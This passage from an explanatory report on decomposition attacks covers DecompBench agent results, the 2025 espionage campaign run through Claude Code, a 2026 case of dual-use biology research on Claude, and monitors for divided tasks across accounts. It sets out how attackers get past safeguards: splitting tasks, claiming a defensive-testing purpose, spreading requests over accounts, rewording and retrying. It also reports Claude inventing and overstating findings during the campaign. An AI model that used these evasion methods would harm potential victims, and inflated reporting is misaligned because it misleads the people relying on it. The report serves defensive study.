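where Δ is the average difference between the model's distribution of answers and the ideal one. As a model improves, Δ shrinks and R has to move closer to R*. If the training data contain the scattered ingredients of a harmful plan, a better model may therefore make the plan easier to recover.

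However, the bound is loose. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so with five questions the formula gives no information once Δ reaches 0.4. Δ covers a whole answer, so in a 200-token answer, a Δ of 0.4 is an average error of only 0.002 per token. The case that larger models increase the risk therefore depends more on the experiments than on the theorem.

### Divided tasks for agents

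Many models now act as agents that operate software, change files and send messages, so they can carry out the parts of a harmful task as well as explain them. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a benchmark to measure this. It contains 253 harmful tasks set in a simulated workplace, in eight categories from data theft to the harassment of employees. Nearly half involve falsified audit records or financial crime.

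The researchers wrote 101 templates by hand. Each is a diagram that breaks a harmful goal into interdependent steps, none of which achieves the goal alone. They filled in the steps from a list of 335 neutral actions available to the agents, and OpenAI's GPT-4o turned the diagrams into written tasks. GPT-4o then divided each task into three to nine subtasks, with an average of six per task and 1,522 in total. For this it received only the harmful task and a description of the workplace, which is roughly what a real attacker would have.

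To check that the subtasks were harmless, the researchers gave each one to three safety classifiers without the original task or the neighbouring subtasks. The classifiers judged between 96.5% and 97.3% of them harmless. One person also labelled a random sample of 150 and agreed with the classifiers in 95% to 99% of cases. Each classifier still flagged roughly 40 to 50 subtasks. If every flagged subtask belonged to a different task, up to a fifth of the tasks would contain a step that a good filter might stop.

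A step can also pass a classifier without being harmless. GPT-4o had instructions to avoid suspicious wording and to keep a task's sensitive details separate from the actions that used them, so some of the benchmark's effect may come from concealment, which a classifier with access to the agent's files might detect. A pure decomposition attack has no such concealment to detect, because ordinary users ask exactly the same questions.

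Each agent received every task both whole and as a series of subtasks. After each subtask, the researchers cleared the conversation to imitate an attacker who uses several accounts, but kept the agent's changes to the workplace. An attack succeeded only if it met every condition for the task. Fixed rules checked about three quarters of the conditions, and GPT-4o judged the rest wholly or in part.

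| Agent | Refused whole task | Refused any subtask | Completed whole task | Completed divided task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 15% | 0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 17% | 0% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 9% | 0% | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| GLM-5.3 | 90% | 6% | 3% | 53% |
| GPT-5 mini | 88% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% | 16% | 32% |

Six of the seven agents refused nearly all the tasks when given them whole, but completed between 43% and 68% of them in pieces. GLM-5.3, whose weights are public, refused whole tasks about as often as the closed models did, and its refusals were about as easy to avoid by dividing the task.

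Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer divided tasks than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking, based on reading the records. But the larger models also refused more often, which could account for about half the gap between the two OpenAI models and a third of the gap between the two Claude models. The researchers ran each of the larger models only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

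When an agent did not complete a divided task, the cause in at least two thirds of cases was a mistake unrelated to safety, such as sending a badly formed command or copying the wrong value. Developers are working to remove such mistakes because they also spoil legitimate work. If they succeed and agents refuse no more often than they do now, more divided attacks will work.

These figures come from tasks designed to divide well. Three of the agents also attempted 365 harmful tasks from an earlier benchmark that was not designed for division. They refused 7% to 24% of the divided versions, compared with 2% to 6% on DecompBench. An attacker whose goal does not divide easily into harmless steps is therefore likely to get more refusals.

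### How much the attacker already has to know

Someone who can divide a dangerous project into the right questions may understand it well enough to complete it without the model, in which case decomposition attacks add little risk. Jones and colleagues agree that an attacker who could produce the harmful result alone would gain no new ability from any combination of models. But they argue that attackers can still benefit when models can do things that no person can, or when an attacker wants to automate the work so that a single plan serves for many targets.

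Their experiments mostly concern automation, where the objection is weak because skilled attackers may want a model's labour more than its knowledge. Kothamasu and colleagues cite an espionage campaign, reported in November 2025, in which the attackers divided their operation into subtasks for Claude.

For an unskilled attacker, the objection depends on whether dividing a task is easier than doing it. It often is; a beginner can work out that a robot needs a battery, motors and sensors without knowing how to choose any of them. In other projects the hard part is knowing what to ask. A model that answers questions well is much less useful to a beginner in those projects, because he may miss a necessary question and get an incomplete answer with no warning.

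In several of the experiments, a weak model divides the task. Glukhov and colleagues compared their small models' predictions before and after the attack, so the leakage they measured is information the attacker did not already have. In the hacking experiment by Jones and colleagues, Mixtral 8x7B proposed its own harmless tasks and doubled its success rate with Claude's help. The smaller Mistral 7B's rate rose only from 2.3% to 5.4%, which suggests that an attacker needs some ability to use the help.

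Sun and colleagues addressed the objection by including only tasks that the attacker's own model could divide but could not complete without the protected service. Such tasks therefore exist, but a collection chosen this way doesn't show how common they are. Liao and colleagues also used a fairly small model to divide the tasks, but their paired comparisons ranked the answering models against one another. The comparisons don't show how much any of those models added to what the small one could have done alone.

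In DecompBench, Kothamasu and colleagues gave the whole tasks to a Llama model with 8 billion weights and no refusals, and it completed none of them. A weak model that is willing to help is therefore not enough for these tasks. But GPT-4o, a much stronger model, divided the tasks, so the result does not show that an attacker with only the weak model could have done so. In *Magnet* (2026), a study of how to detect misuse across sessions, experts divided the tasks, so it does not show that non-experts could.

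None of these experiments measured how well inexperienced people divide a dangerous task, or whether they can recognise a wrong answer. If an attack depends on six answers, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is only 53%. Someone who doesn't know the subject may not notice an error. An expert is more likely to notice it, but also needs the answers less.

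Some attackers may not have to divide the task. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning an open-weight model on harmless answers from a guarded model could close about 40% of the gap in harmful capability between the open-weight model and an unrestricted leading one.

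## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Like the attackers in the decomposition experiments, they had divided the work into tasks that looked routine. The main source on the case is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins but did not name the victims.

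The November report gave no evidence for blaming China, but Anthropic's staff later offered some. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, mentioned overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state groups. Logan Graham, who heads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous capabilities, testified to Congress in December 2025. He cited the network the hackers used to hide their location, their choice of targets, and working hours that matched China's, including lunch breaks and national holidays (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Anyone can imitate working hours, so the network evidence matters more, but Anthropic has not published it. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that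 China does not support hacking, according to a New York Times report cited in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

### Routine tasks and a false purpose

The hackers used Claude Code, a product that lets Claude write and run software with little supervision. They built a program around it that gave small technical jobs to many copies of Claude, tracked each attack's progress and combined the results across sessions. Anthropic found that each job looked legitimate in isolation, which leaves a filter that judges one request at a time with little evidence of an attack.

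Splitting the attack into steps probably wouldn't have been enough to get Claude's help. Claude did some of the splitting, so at least one copy probably had more than one step in its context. Some steps, such as looking for weaknesses in a company's network, are also suspicious on their own unless the company has agreed to them. The hackers therefore claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. This was plausible because companies pay specialists to attack their networks and report the flaws. Such tests involve much the same work as a real attack, and Claude had no reliable way to check whether the network's owner had given permission.

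The false purpose made each step look acceptable, and splitting the task hid how the steps fitted together. Anthropic did not report how well either method worked alone, so the case is weaker evidence about splitting than the controlled experiments are. It does show that attackers used splitting against a commercial service, and that its safeguards did not stop them at first.

### What people still had to do

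Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, including the move from studying a network to breaking into it, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In its shorter web summary of the same name (2025), Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

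It is unclear what the 80% to 90% figure measures. In its report, Anthropic applies it to tactical work and puts the human share at 10% to 20% of total effort, while Graham described it as a share of tasks. The report also gives times for two examples. In one, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and testing a way into a network, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the result. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting data, and the person spent 5 to 20 minutes. If the shortest times occurred together, and so did the longest, people accounted for about 3% to 5% of the time in these examples.

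None of these figures appears to include building the framework, which Klein told CyberScoop was the hardest part and took the most human labour. He thought the same operation would have needed a team of about ten without the model, but said it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". By his account, the model helped skilled people, who had already put a lot into the system, get more done.

Claude's mistakes also limited the campaign. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The hackers had to check its claims, which used up some of the time they had saved. Most of the attempted break-ins failed, but Anthropic did not say how many failed because of Claude's errors and how many because of good defences.

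The hackers relied mostly on freely available security tools, and Graham told Congress that they used no fundamentally new techniques. This concerned Anthropic because less experienced groups could assemble the same tools. Whether such groups could run a similar campaign was debatable in 2025, when a skilled team still had to build the framework. By September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), anyone could download programs that reproduced much of it. Anthropic had by then found state groups, criminals and lone activists working the same way.

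### What Anthropic could do as the host

Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first attack it could confirm. The company uses several automated systems to look for suspicious activity, including classifiers for cyber misuse and rules that search for known malicious patterns. One of these systems flagged the activity, and staff began investigating immediately. Over the next ten days they banned accounts as they identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. They also used Claude to analyse the large amount of data.

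The attack could make several requests a second, and Representative Seth Magaziner asked why it had taken two weeks to detect. Graham replied that the hackers had concealed where their traffic came from, split the attack into harmless-looking parts and deceived the model about its purpose. They had also spread the parts across many accounts, each with its own copies of Claude. Magaziner thought that a request for help in finding vulnerabilities should be flagged immediately. But security staff make such requests every day, so blocking them all would mostly block defenders.

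According to Anthropic, the hackers' sustained activity eventually led to their detection. The company could detect it because all the requests passed through its service, however many accounts the hackers used. With a downloaded model, the records would have stayed on the hackers' own computers. Anthropic used what it learned to improve its cyber classifiers and began working on ways to detect autonomous attacks early and to investigate operations spread over many accounts.

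These powers apply only to the hackers' use of Claude. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to some victims' networks to other teams for longer-term use. Banning the Claude accounts would not remove those teams from the networks, so for these victims the warning probably mattered more than the ban.

### Criticism of the report

Security companies that describe an attack usually publish indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as the addresses of the attacking computers. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that an organisation that finds the same traces in its own records can infer that the same group attacked it. Anthropic's report contained no indicators. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised this omission and said that the techniques were all familiar and that existing tools could detect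 them. A consultant called the report "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them publicly. Graham later said the recipients included other leading AI developers. This partly answers the complaint, because the companies best placed to find the same hackers on their own services could look for them. However, an organisation outside these arrangements still could not check its own network unless Anthropic contacted it, and independent researchers could not test Anthropic's account.

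Anthropic has since changed its practice somewhat. Its September 2026 report includes indicators for several newer cases. In one, which Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, the hackers stole data and delivered malware through hotel wifi, a method Microsoft had described publicly that July. Readers can therefore compare part of that account with another company's findings, which they could not do with the original report on GTG-1002.

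The degree of autonomy was also hard to check. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that its report did not show which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had to intervene or how reliable the results were. She wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. Some of these could help other attackers, but Anthropic could have published error rates or the number of interventions with much less risk.

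Some early descriptions overstated the campaign. In its summary, Anthropic described a large attack carried out "without substantial human intervention", which is hard to reconcile with Klein's account of people building the framework and reviewing its results. Anthropic also first wrote there that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. CyberScoop opened an otherwise sceptical article by saying that Anthropic had reported at least 30 breaches, but 30 was roughly the number of targets.

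Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why a Chinese state group would use an American model whose developer was likely to notice, when it could build something in private. She suggested that the hackers wanted publicity, as a message to Washington. However, they tried to hide their location and spread the work over many accounts, which is evidence against this idea. Graham said they probably chose Claude because it was good at coding and at working independently.

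The critics mainly complained that outsiders could not verify the report; they did not disprove that the campaign happened. The evidence that Claude carried out parts of real attacks comes from Anthropic's own records, which nobody else could examine in full. The exact share of the work Claude did is much less certain, because even Anthropic's staff described the measure differently.

### Biological research found in 2026

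In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which working scientists had used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believed it was the first private company to publish such evidence from its own platform. The research was dual-use, so the same findings could help make a vaccine or treatment as well as a weapon, and Anthropic did not claim that the scientists intended harm. Some headlines went further, including *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (Combs, 2026) and The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

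The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. The classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, but Anthropic still investigated because the applicants appeared to be civilians planning to do this work at a military research institute.

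The request came from a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a service that does not retain the content of requests. Its developers had also built a way to send a competitor's model the questions that Claude refused. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the networks that carried the traffic, and alerted governments and the other AI companies affected.

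Anthropic stated that it had disrupted the activity in every case in its report, but this operator was back within days. Within weeks it was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform further, and the scientists could still reach Claude through partners that kept no records. The new version sent biology questions to more permissive models from the start. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developers had falsely described the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. The espionage campaign also used a false description to make its work look legitimate.

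The other cases show where the classifiers worked and where they did not apply:

| Research | What happened on Claude |
|---|---|
| Bird flu that infects mammals | Classifiers kept the researcher to two of the weakest models, over several weeks and thousands of messages |
| Viruses related to smallpox | Opus 5, a much stronger model, drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| Animal venoms | The work went ahead largely unimpeded |
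| Redesigned toxins | The work went ahead largely unimpeded, and the researcher asked Claude to keep the toxins' descriptions vague in progress reports |

Anthropic judged that the weaker models gave the bird flu researcher mostly clerical help. The classifiers did not block the last three projects because Anthropic had designed the classifiers mainly to keep novices from making known weapons. These projects concerned new compounds or had a plausible medical aim, and a classifier cannot reliably detect what an expert intends to do with such results. Anthropic concluded that it would have to restrict its most advanced biological capabilities to verified users and keep enough data to detect misuse.

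Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, along with many technical details. According to The New York Times, it did so partly because it was unsure of the scientists' aims. This protects people who may have done nothing wrong, but it also prevents outside biologists from judging how dangerous the work was. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversaries, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

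In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic said it banned the accounts because the researchers had used Claude from regions it does not serve. It could enforce that rule without proving what the research was for. If a scientist had asked the same questions from a supported country, Anthropic would have had to decide whether the work itself justified a ban.

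## Detecting divided tasks across many requests and accounts

A service has the best chance of catching a decomposition attack when one person asks all the questions in one conversation. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested this by treating exercises from hacking competitions as forbidden tasks. When the attacker gave a model the steps of an exercise one after another in a single session, a monitor that read the session caught essentially every attempt. The monitor also flagged about 5% of harmless sessions, which would be about 50,000 a day on a service with a million daily sessions. Six people later spent two months trying to break the team's defences. They divided a task within one conversation 29 times, and the defences caught all 29 attempts.

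A monitor of this kind has to judge the conversation as a whole. In 2025, Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues proposed lightweight sequential monitors for divided tasks. In Sun and colleagues' description, the monitor judges each new request together with the earlier dialogue. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), a paper on defences that read whole conversations, points out that averaging a separate score for each message would not work, because six mild questions have a mild average even if they are harmful in combination. It describes an alternative called TurnGate, which reads the history along with the model's proposed answer and blocks the first answer that would make the harm possible.

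The timing of the check matters too. The monitor in *THRD* (2026) evaluates an answer only after the user has received it, and uses the result to judge the next message. This suits the gradually escalating attacks it was designed for, but in a divided task, the answer already sent may be the last piece the attacker needed.

### One account, many conversations

An attacker can avoid these monitors by starting a new conversation for every question. The operator can respond by keeping a history for each account. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for such defences. The test needed new questions because two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of an existing set on hazardous knowledge, leaving almost no refusals for an attacker to get around.

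The team had GPT-4.1 rewrite the old questions to make them more harmful, then kept only those that met three conditions: several strong models agreed on the answer, Claude refused the question, and two weaker models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. Only 50 biology questions out of several thousand passed, along with 15 on cybersecurity. Agreement between models replaced expert checking, so some of the "correct" answers may be wrong.

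On the biology questions, a model with 7 billion weights did little better than guessing. GPT-5 got 1.3% right when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best of four jailbreaks raised this to 18.7%, and dividing the questions raised it to 50.6%. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused less often, the best jailbreaks did slightly better than division. The benefit of division also depended on the attacker's own model. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model, scored 73% with or without GPT-5's help.

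Brown and colleagues measured detection by the probability that a detector gives a random harmful item a higher score than a random harmless one. On this measure, guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. A standard safety classifier that read one prompt at a time got 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the pieces of divided questions. After training on examples of the same attacks, it got 0.89 and 0.76, so the pieces were still harder to recognise.

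The simplest defence that uses past prompts reads as many of an account's most recent prompts as fit in the classifier's context. An attacker can defeat it by asking enough harmless questions between the pieces of a harmful task to push the earlier pieces out. The team's improved version, the buffer defence, scores every prompt when it arrives and keeps the 30 most suspicious from the account's whole history. A language model then reads those 30 together and decides whether to block the user. Harmless questions no longer push out the pieces, as long as the pieces look at least slightly more suspicious than the questions.

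With a 70-billion-weight model as the judge, the buffer raised the detection score from 0.71 to 0.86. With the smaller trained classifier, the score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Even the better result left too many false alarms for automatic bans. When one in a hundred of an attacker's prompts was harmful and the threshold was low enough to catch 90% of attackers, only 13% of the flagged users were attackers. The paper also lists a false-positive rate of 87%, which is almost certainly the share of flagged users who were innocent, because the two figures add up to 100% in every row of the results. The true false-positive rate is the share of all innocent users who were flagged. It could be much lower, and the paper's table does not show it.

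### Clusters of requests from different accounts

All this assumes that the operator can trace the requests to one account. In their 2026 study, Brown and colleagues built an attack in which the open-weight gpt-oss-120b divided each exercise among several copies of GPT-5.2. Each copy worked in a fresh session and received a description that made its job look like ordinary engineering. gpt-oss-120b solved none of the hard exercises alone, but 37% to 40% of them with the copies' help. The monitor that had caught nearly every attack carried out in a single session caught only about a fifth of these divided attacks.

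The team's defence looks for related requests across the whole service. It gives each request a suspicion score and an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the request's meaning. It then uses the embedding to add the request to the cluster of similar requests with the nearest centre, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough. Comparing a request with cluster centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. When the most suspicious requests in a cluster have a high enough combined score, a language model reads them together and decides whether they form an attack. About 99% of requests never reach this step and are barely delayed.

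Brown and colleagues hid the attacks among harmless conversations, mostly from programming agents. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the best setting of the clustering monitor caught 87% of attacks and blocked about 3% of harmless conversations. A monitor without clusters caught 75% while blocking a similar share of harmless conversations. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the clustering monitor caught 66% and the monitor without clusters caught 55%, each blocking 1.5% of harmless conversations. The clustering monitor's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew, and harmful conversations would be far rarer still on a commercial service.

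Two features of the test favour the defender. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its requests, though a real attacker could retry that request. The harmless traffic came from general collections, so it may have contained few people doing the same work as the attacker. On a real service, security staff ask for exactly the same pieces, and their requests could end up in the same clusters as the attacker's.

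The six testers found they could delay detection by describing related jobs in different words, which spread the attack over several clusters. The team changed the monitor to check groups of nearby clusters. To the team's surprise, this change also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tend to reuse variants of a prompt when they switch accounts.

### When identical traffic has two explanations

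In an August 2026 preprint, Sun and colleagues asked what would happen if an attacker left no such traces. They distinguished linkable groups from access coalitions. A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can connect, for example through an account, a payment method or the timing of messages. An access coalition is the person or people who can combine a set of answers. A coalition may spread its requests across many groups, and several unconnected people may share a group, such as an office account.

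Suppose three new accounts ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. They could belong to one person who is building a forbidden robot, or to three strangers. If the wording, timing and account details are the same in both cases, no rule can tell the cases apart, and the service must make the same decisions in both. If it answers all three questions, the robot gets built only in the first case, but that difference arises after the answers leave the service.

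The proof also applies to anything the service computes from those requests, including draft answers, classifier scores and the model's activations. Better classifiers and probes can identify more accurately what a request would provide, but they can't identify who will combine the answers. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign spread their work over many accounts, and Anthropic still linked the accounts. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only attackers who have removed every usable connection.

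A service could still block some requests without knowing which ones belong to an attack. Sun and colleagues calculate the best possible result for a defender who knows exactly which piece of which forbidden task each request provides. If the attacker gets one attempt at each piece and is indistinguishable from ordinary users, the lowest achievable attack success rate is

1 − B/D, or zero if B is greater than D

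where B is the number of ordinary requests for the pieces that the defender is prepared to block. To find D, take each task's least requested piece, count the ordinary requests for it, and add up the counts.

In the robot example, suppose 40 ordinary users ask about batteries, 25 about motors and 10 about sensors. Refusing every question about sensors would stop the robot and block 10 ordinary users, the fewest possible. If the operator will accept only 4 false blocks on average, it can apply this rule with a probability of 0.4, and the attack succeeds 60% of the time. In the paper's data, D is 1,998, out of 11,393 ordinary requests for the same pieces. Blocking 1% of those requests, about 114, would leave an attack success rate of 94% if every task got equal protection.

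### Why familiar users make defence easier

The result changes if the service can recognise ordinary users. Suppose most people who ask about sensors work for a few engineering firms that have used the service for years. The service can answer these accounts and refuse the question when it comes from an unfamiliar one. An attacker who opens a new account for each question as a precaution then stands out for doing so. The service will also refuse legitimate newcomers, but this does little harm if there are few of them.

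Sun and colleagues measured how much this helps. When each ordinary user arrived through a new, unconnected account, stopping all the attacks meant blocking 17.5% of ordinary requests for the pieces. When the users who wanted a given piece arrived through one stable group, blocking about 0.8% was enough. The researchers also tried random groupings between these extremes. With false blocks limited to 1%, the typical attack success rate was about 80%, but it ranged from roughly 36% to 91% across most of the groupings. How much this would help a real service depends on how its users are grouped, which no public data show.

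### Ten policies on the same tasks

Sun and colleagues' experiment used the 91 tasks, 365 pieces and 11,393 matched harmless requests mentioned earlier. The tasks were synthetic programming jobs with a forbidden purpose. Automatic tests checked that each piece of code worked and that the pieces worked together, so fluent but useless answers did not count. The researchers also rotated which matched request supplied the attacker's answer, so that a defence could not succeed by recognising one wording.

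They used most of the tasks to train the defences, adapt the attacks and set thresholds. The main results come from the remaining 21 tasks, and a second test used 23 tasks from 11 families new to the defences. A policy could block at most 1% of matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. All ten policies met the 0.5% limit. The table gives results for a single attempt at each piece.

| Policy | Main test: attacks that succeeded | Main test: matched requests blocked | New families: attacks that succeeded | New families: matched requests blocked |
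|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word patterns | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Safety classifier, one request at a time | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| Comparison with similar earlier requests | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clusters across accounts | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Comparison with known forbidden tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
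| Record of what each request provides | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching to known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Exact knowledge of every piece | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

No policy that stayed within both limits stopped more than a few per cent of attacks. The running summary, adapted from the 2025 sequential monitors, appeared effective on the new families but also blocked almost two thirds of the matched requests. Several other policies blocked nothing because the threshold that met the limits during calibration was too high for any request to reach.

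These results are weak evidence against the original monitors. Sun and colleagues adapted the cluster policy from Brown and colleagues, who had used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, but they used a model with 2 billion weights for all four policies that relied on a language model's judgement. These judges read only the first 400 characters of each request. In 2,488 of the 2,491 matched requests in the main test, those characters were background text added by the researchers' own process, so the judge read none of the actual question. When the researchers removed this text, the judges' scores still could not separate the attackers' original requests from matched ones, but this check does not show how well a stronger monitor would do.

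The last row is better evidence because that policy made no mistakes about what a request provided. It kept one record for the whole service and refused any request that would complete a forbidden set. This stopped every attack, but it also treated unrelated users as if they were working together. When the policy kept a separate record for each account, it blocked no matched requests, but it also stopped no attacks because the attacker used a new account for each piece. The researchers calculated that a policy that also knew whose answers ended up together would stop every attack without blocking anyone else.

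Detection also depends on how many ordinary users want the same pieces. In the second test, when there were only as many matched requests as attack requests, the running summary stayed within the limits and held the success rate to about 40% on the first attempt. Detection is therefore more promising for tasks that need at least one unusual piece.

### The effect of trying again

A blocked attacker can reword a question or send it from another account. If an attempt at piece i has an independent probability rᵢ of getting through, and the attacker makes up to R attempts at each piece, the chance of collecting all n pieces is

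[1 − (1 − r₁)ᴿ] × [1 − (1 − r₂)ᴿ] × … × [1 − (1 − rₙ)ᴿ]

If a task is split into three pieces and each attempt at a piece has a 50% chance of success, an attacker who tries each piece once succeeds 12.5% of the time. With up to five attempts at each piece, the attacker succeeds 91% of the time. The attacker also learns from each attempt. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, an attacker with a fixed approach had a median success rate of 47.2%, and one who used a standard trial-and-error algorithm reached 99.4%. The algorithm required only a record of whether the service had allowed or blocked each request. The service cannot learn from blocks in the same way, because a block does not show whether the sender was an attacker.

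Retries also weakened defences that had worked against a single attempt. With recognisable groups of ordinary users and a 1% limit on false blocks, the best defence could stop every attack that made one attempt, but attacks succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. In a preliminary check that the benchmark could detect a good defence, one policy stopped every attack on the first attempt and almost none after one retry. On the new families, with many matched requests, every policy within the limits let through at least 99% of attacks on the first attempt and all of them by the second.

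Part of this effect comes from how the paper counts false blocks. Ordinary users also retry, and a service that wants to keep an attacker out has to refuse them each time. If every refusal counts, retries use up the allowance for false blocks, and the defender has to block less often. The paper also gives the result when an ordinary user counts only once, and only if every attempt fails. The number of retries then makes no difference to the best achievable defence, provided that the service refuses a chosen piece consistently. An operator that cares mostly about people who never get an answer can therefore block more often than the main result suggests.

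### What the false blocks add up to

The paper combines both kinds of false block in a formula for the share of all harmless requests that a service denies:

β = π·m + (1 − π)·b

Here π is the share of harmless requests that ask for the same thing as a piece of some attack, m is the share of those that the service blocks, and b is the share of all other harmless requests that it blocks.

Suppose a service receives 10 million harmless requests, 2% of which resemble pieces of an attack. If it blocks 1% of those and 0.5% of the rest, it blocks 0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.005 = 0.0051, or 0.51%, of all requests. Of these 51,000 blocked requests, 2,000 resemble pieces of an attack and 49,000 are unrelated to any forbidden task.

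The total can also hide whose requests are denied. At the rate in the main test, the policy with exact knowledge would deny 22.3% of the 200,000 requests on the same service that resemble attack pieces, and none of the others. It would stop every attack while denying about 44,600 requests, fewer than the 51,000 above. Sun and colleagues reject this way of counting because it understates the burden of a defence, and they set a separate limit for people who want the same pieces. Their objection is reasonable for cybersecurity, where those people include many defenders. But an operator might accept these denials to prevent a much worse harm, if it could identify the pieces reliably. The finding that no policy was acceptable depends on the 1% limit as well as on the mathematics.

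The result has other limitations. It assumes that the attacker can open new accounts that look like those of ordinary users, and the calculations leave out the cost of doing so. The tasks are all artificial programming tasks, and the researchers decided how users were grouped. Other researchers have had little time to check the work. The argument about identical traffic is sound under its assumptions, but the percentages should not be applied to a commercial service.

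### Ways to give the service more information

The technical case for identity checks follows from the argument about identical traffic. If a service knows that three accounts belong to one person, it can combine the questions from all three into one history. Brown and colleagues suggest stronger identity or payment checks for this reason, and note that frequent switching between accounts may look unusual. But linking accounts only returns the operator to the case of one account with a long history, where most of the users flagged by the buffer defence were still innocent. An attacker can also recruit other people or use stolen identities.

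Requiring identity documents would considerably reduce users' privacy. The operator would hold a record linking a person's legal name to everything they have asked, perhaps about an illness or a crime. Someone without accepted documents would lose access, and so might someone with a good reason to stay anonymous. Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials, which can prove a fact about a user without revealing who the user is. To help detect tasks divided across accounts, a credential would have to let the service recognise the same person in each account, so some loss of privacy is unavoidable even if the name stays hidden.

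Charging for new accounts would reveal less about users, but it might not deter a serious attacker. In the test on new families, an undefended service received an average of 3.45 requests per attack, each from a new account. At $20 per account, the average attack would cost $69 more. A state hacking group could easily afford that, but a student who wanted a single account might be unable to pay the fee. Limiting how fast new accounts can send requests has a similar drawback, because it slows down every new user.

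Authorisation ties permission to a particular job. A security tester could show that a company had agreed to a test, and the service would then help only with that company's network. This would establish whether the network's owner had given permission, which Claude could not determine in the espionage case. But someone would have to check the documents, and independent researchers who look for flaws without a contract would find it harder to get help.

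A service can also control how people use its answers by running the code it writes in its own restricted environment instead of handing it over. It can then observe what the pieces do together and stop them. However, the operator would see more of its customers' data and activities, and customers could not freely use the code elsewhere. This method suits agents better than plain questions, because anyone can copy a written explanation and use it later.

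Each of these measures works only on requests that reach the service. An attacker can send some of the questions to a downloaded model or to another company's model, and unless the companies share records, neither company has the full history.

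## Removing refusals from Llama, Gemma and other downloadable models

Someone who can remove a downloaded model's refusals doesn't have to divide a harmful task into innocent questions. In 2023, removing them took some knowledge of machine learning and, for the largest Llama 2 model, up to $200. By May 2026, a newspaper could remove them from a newer Llama model in under ten minutes with a free tool.

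### Fine-tuning on a handful of examples

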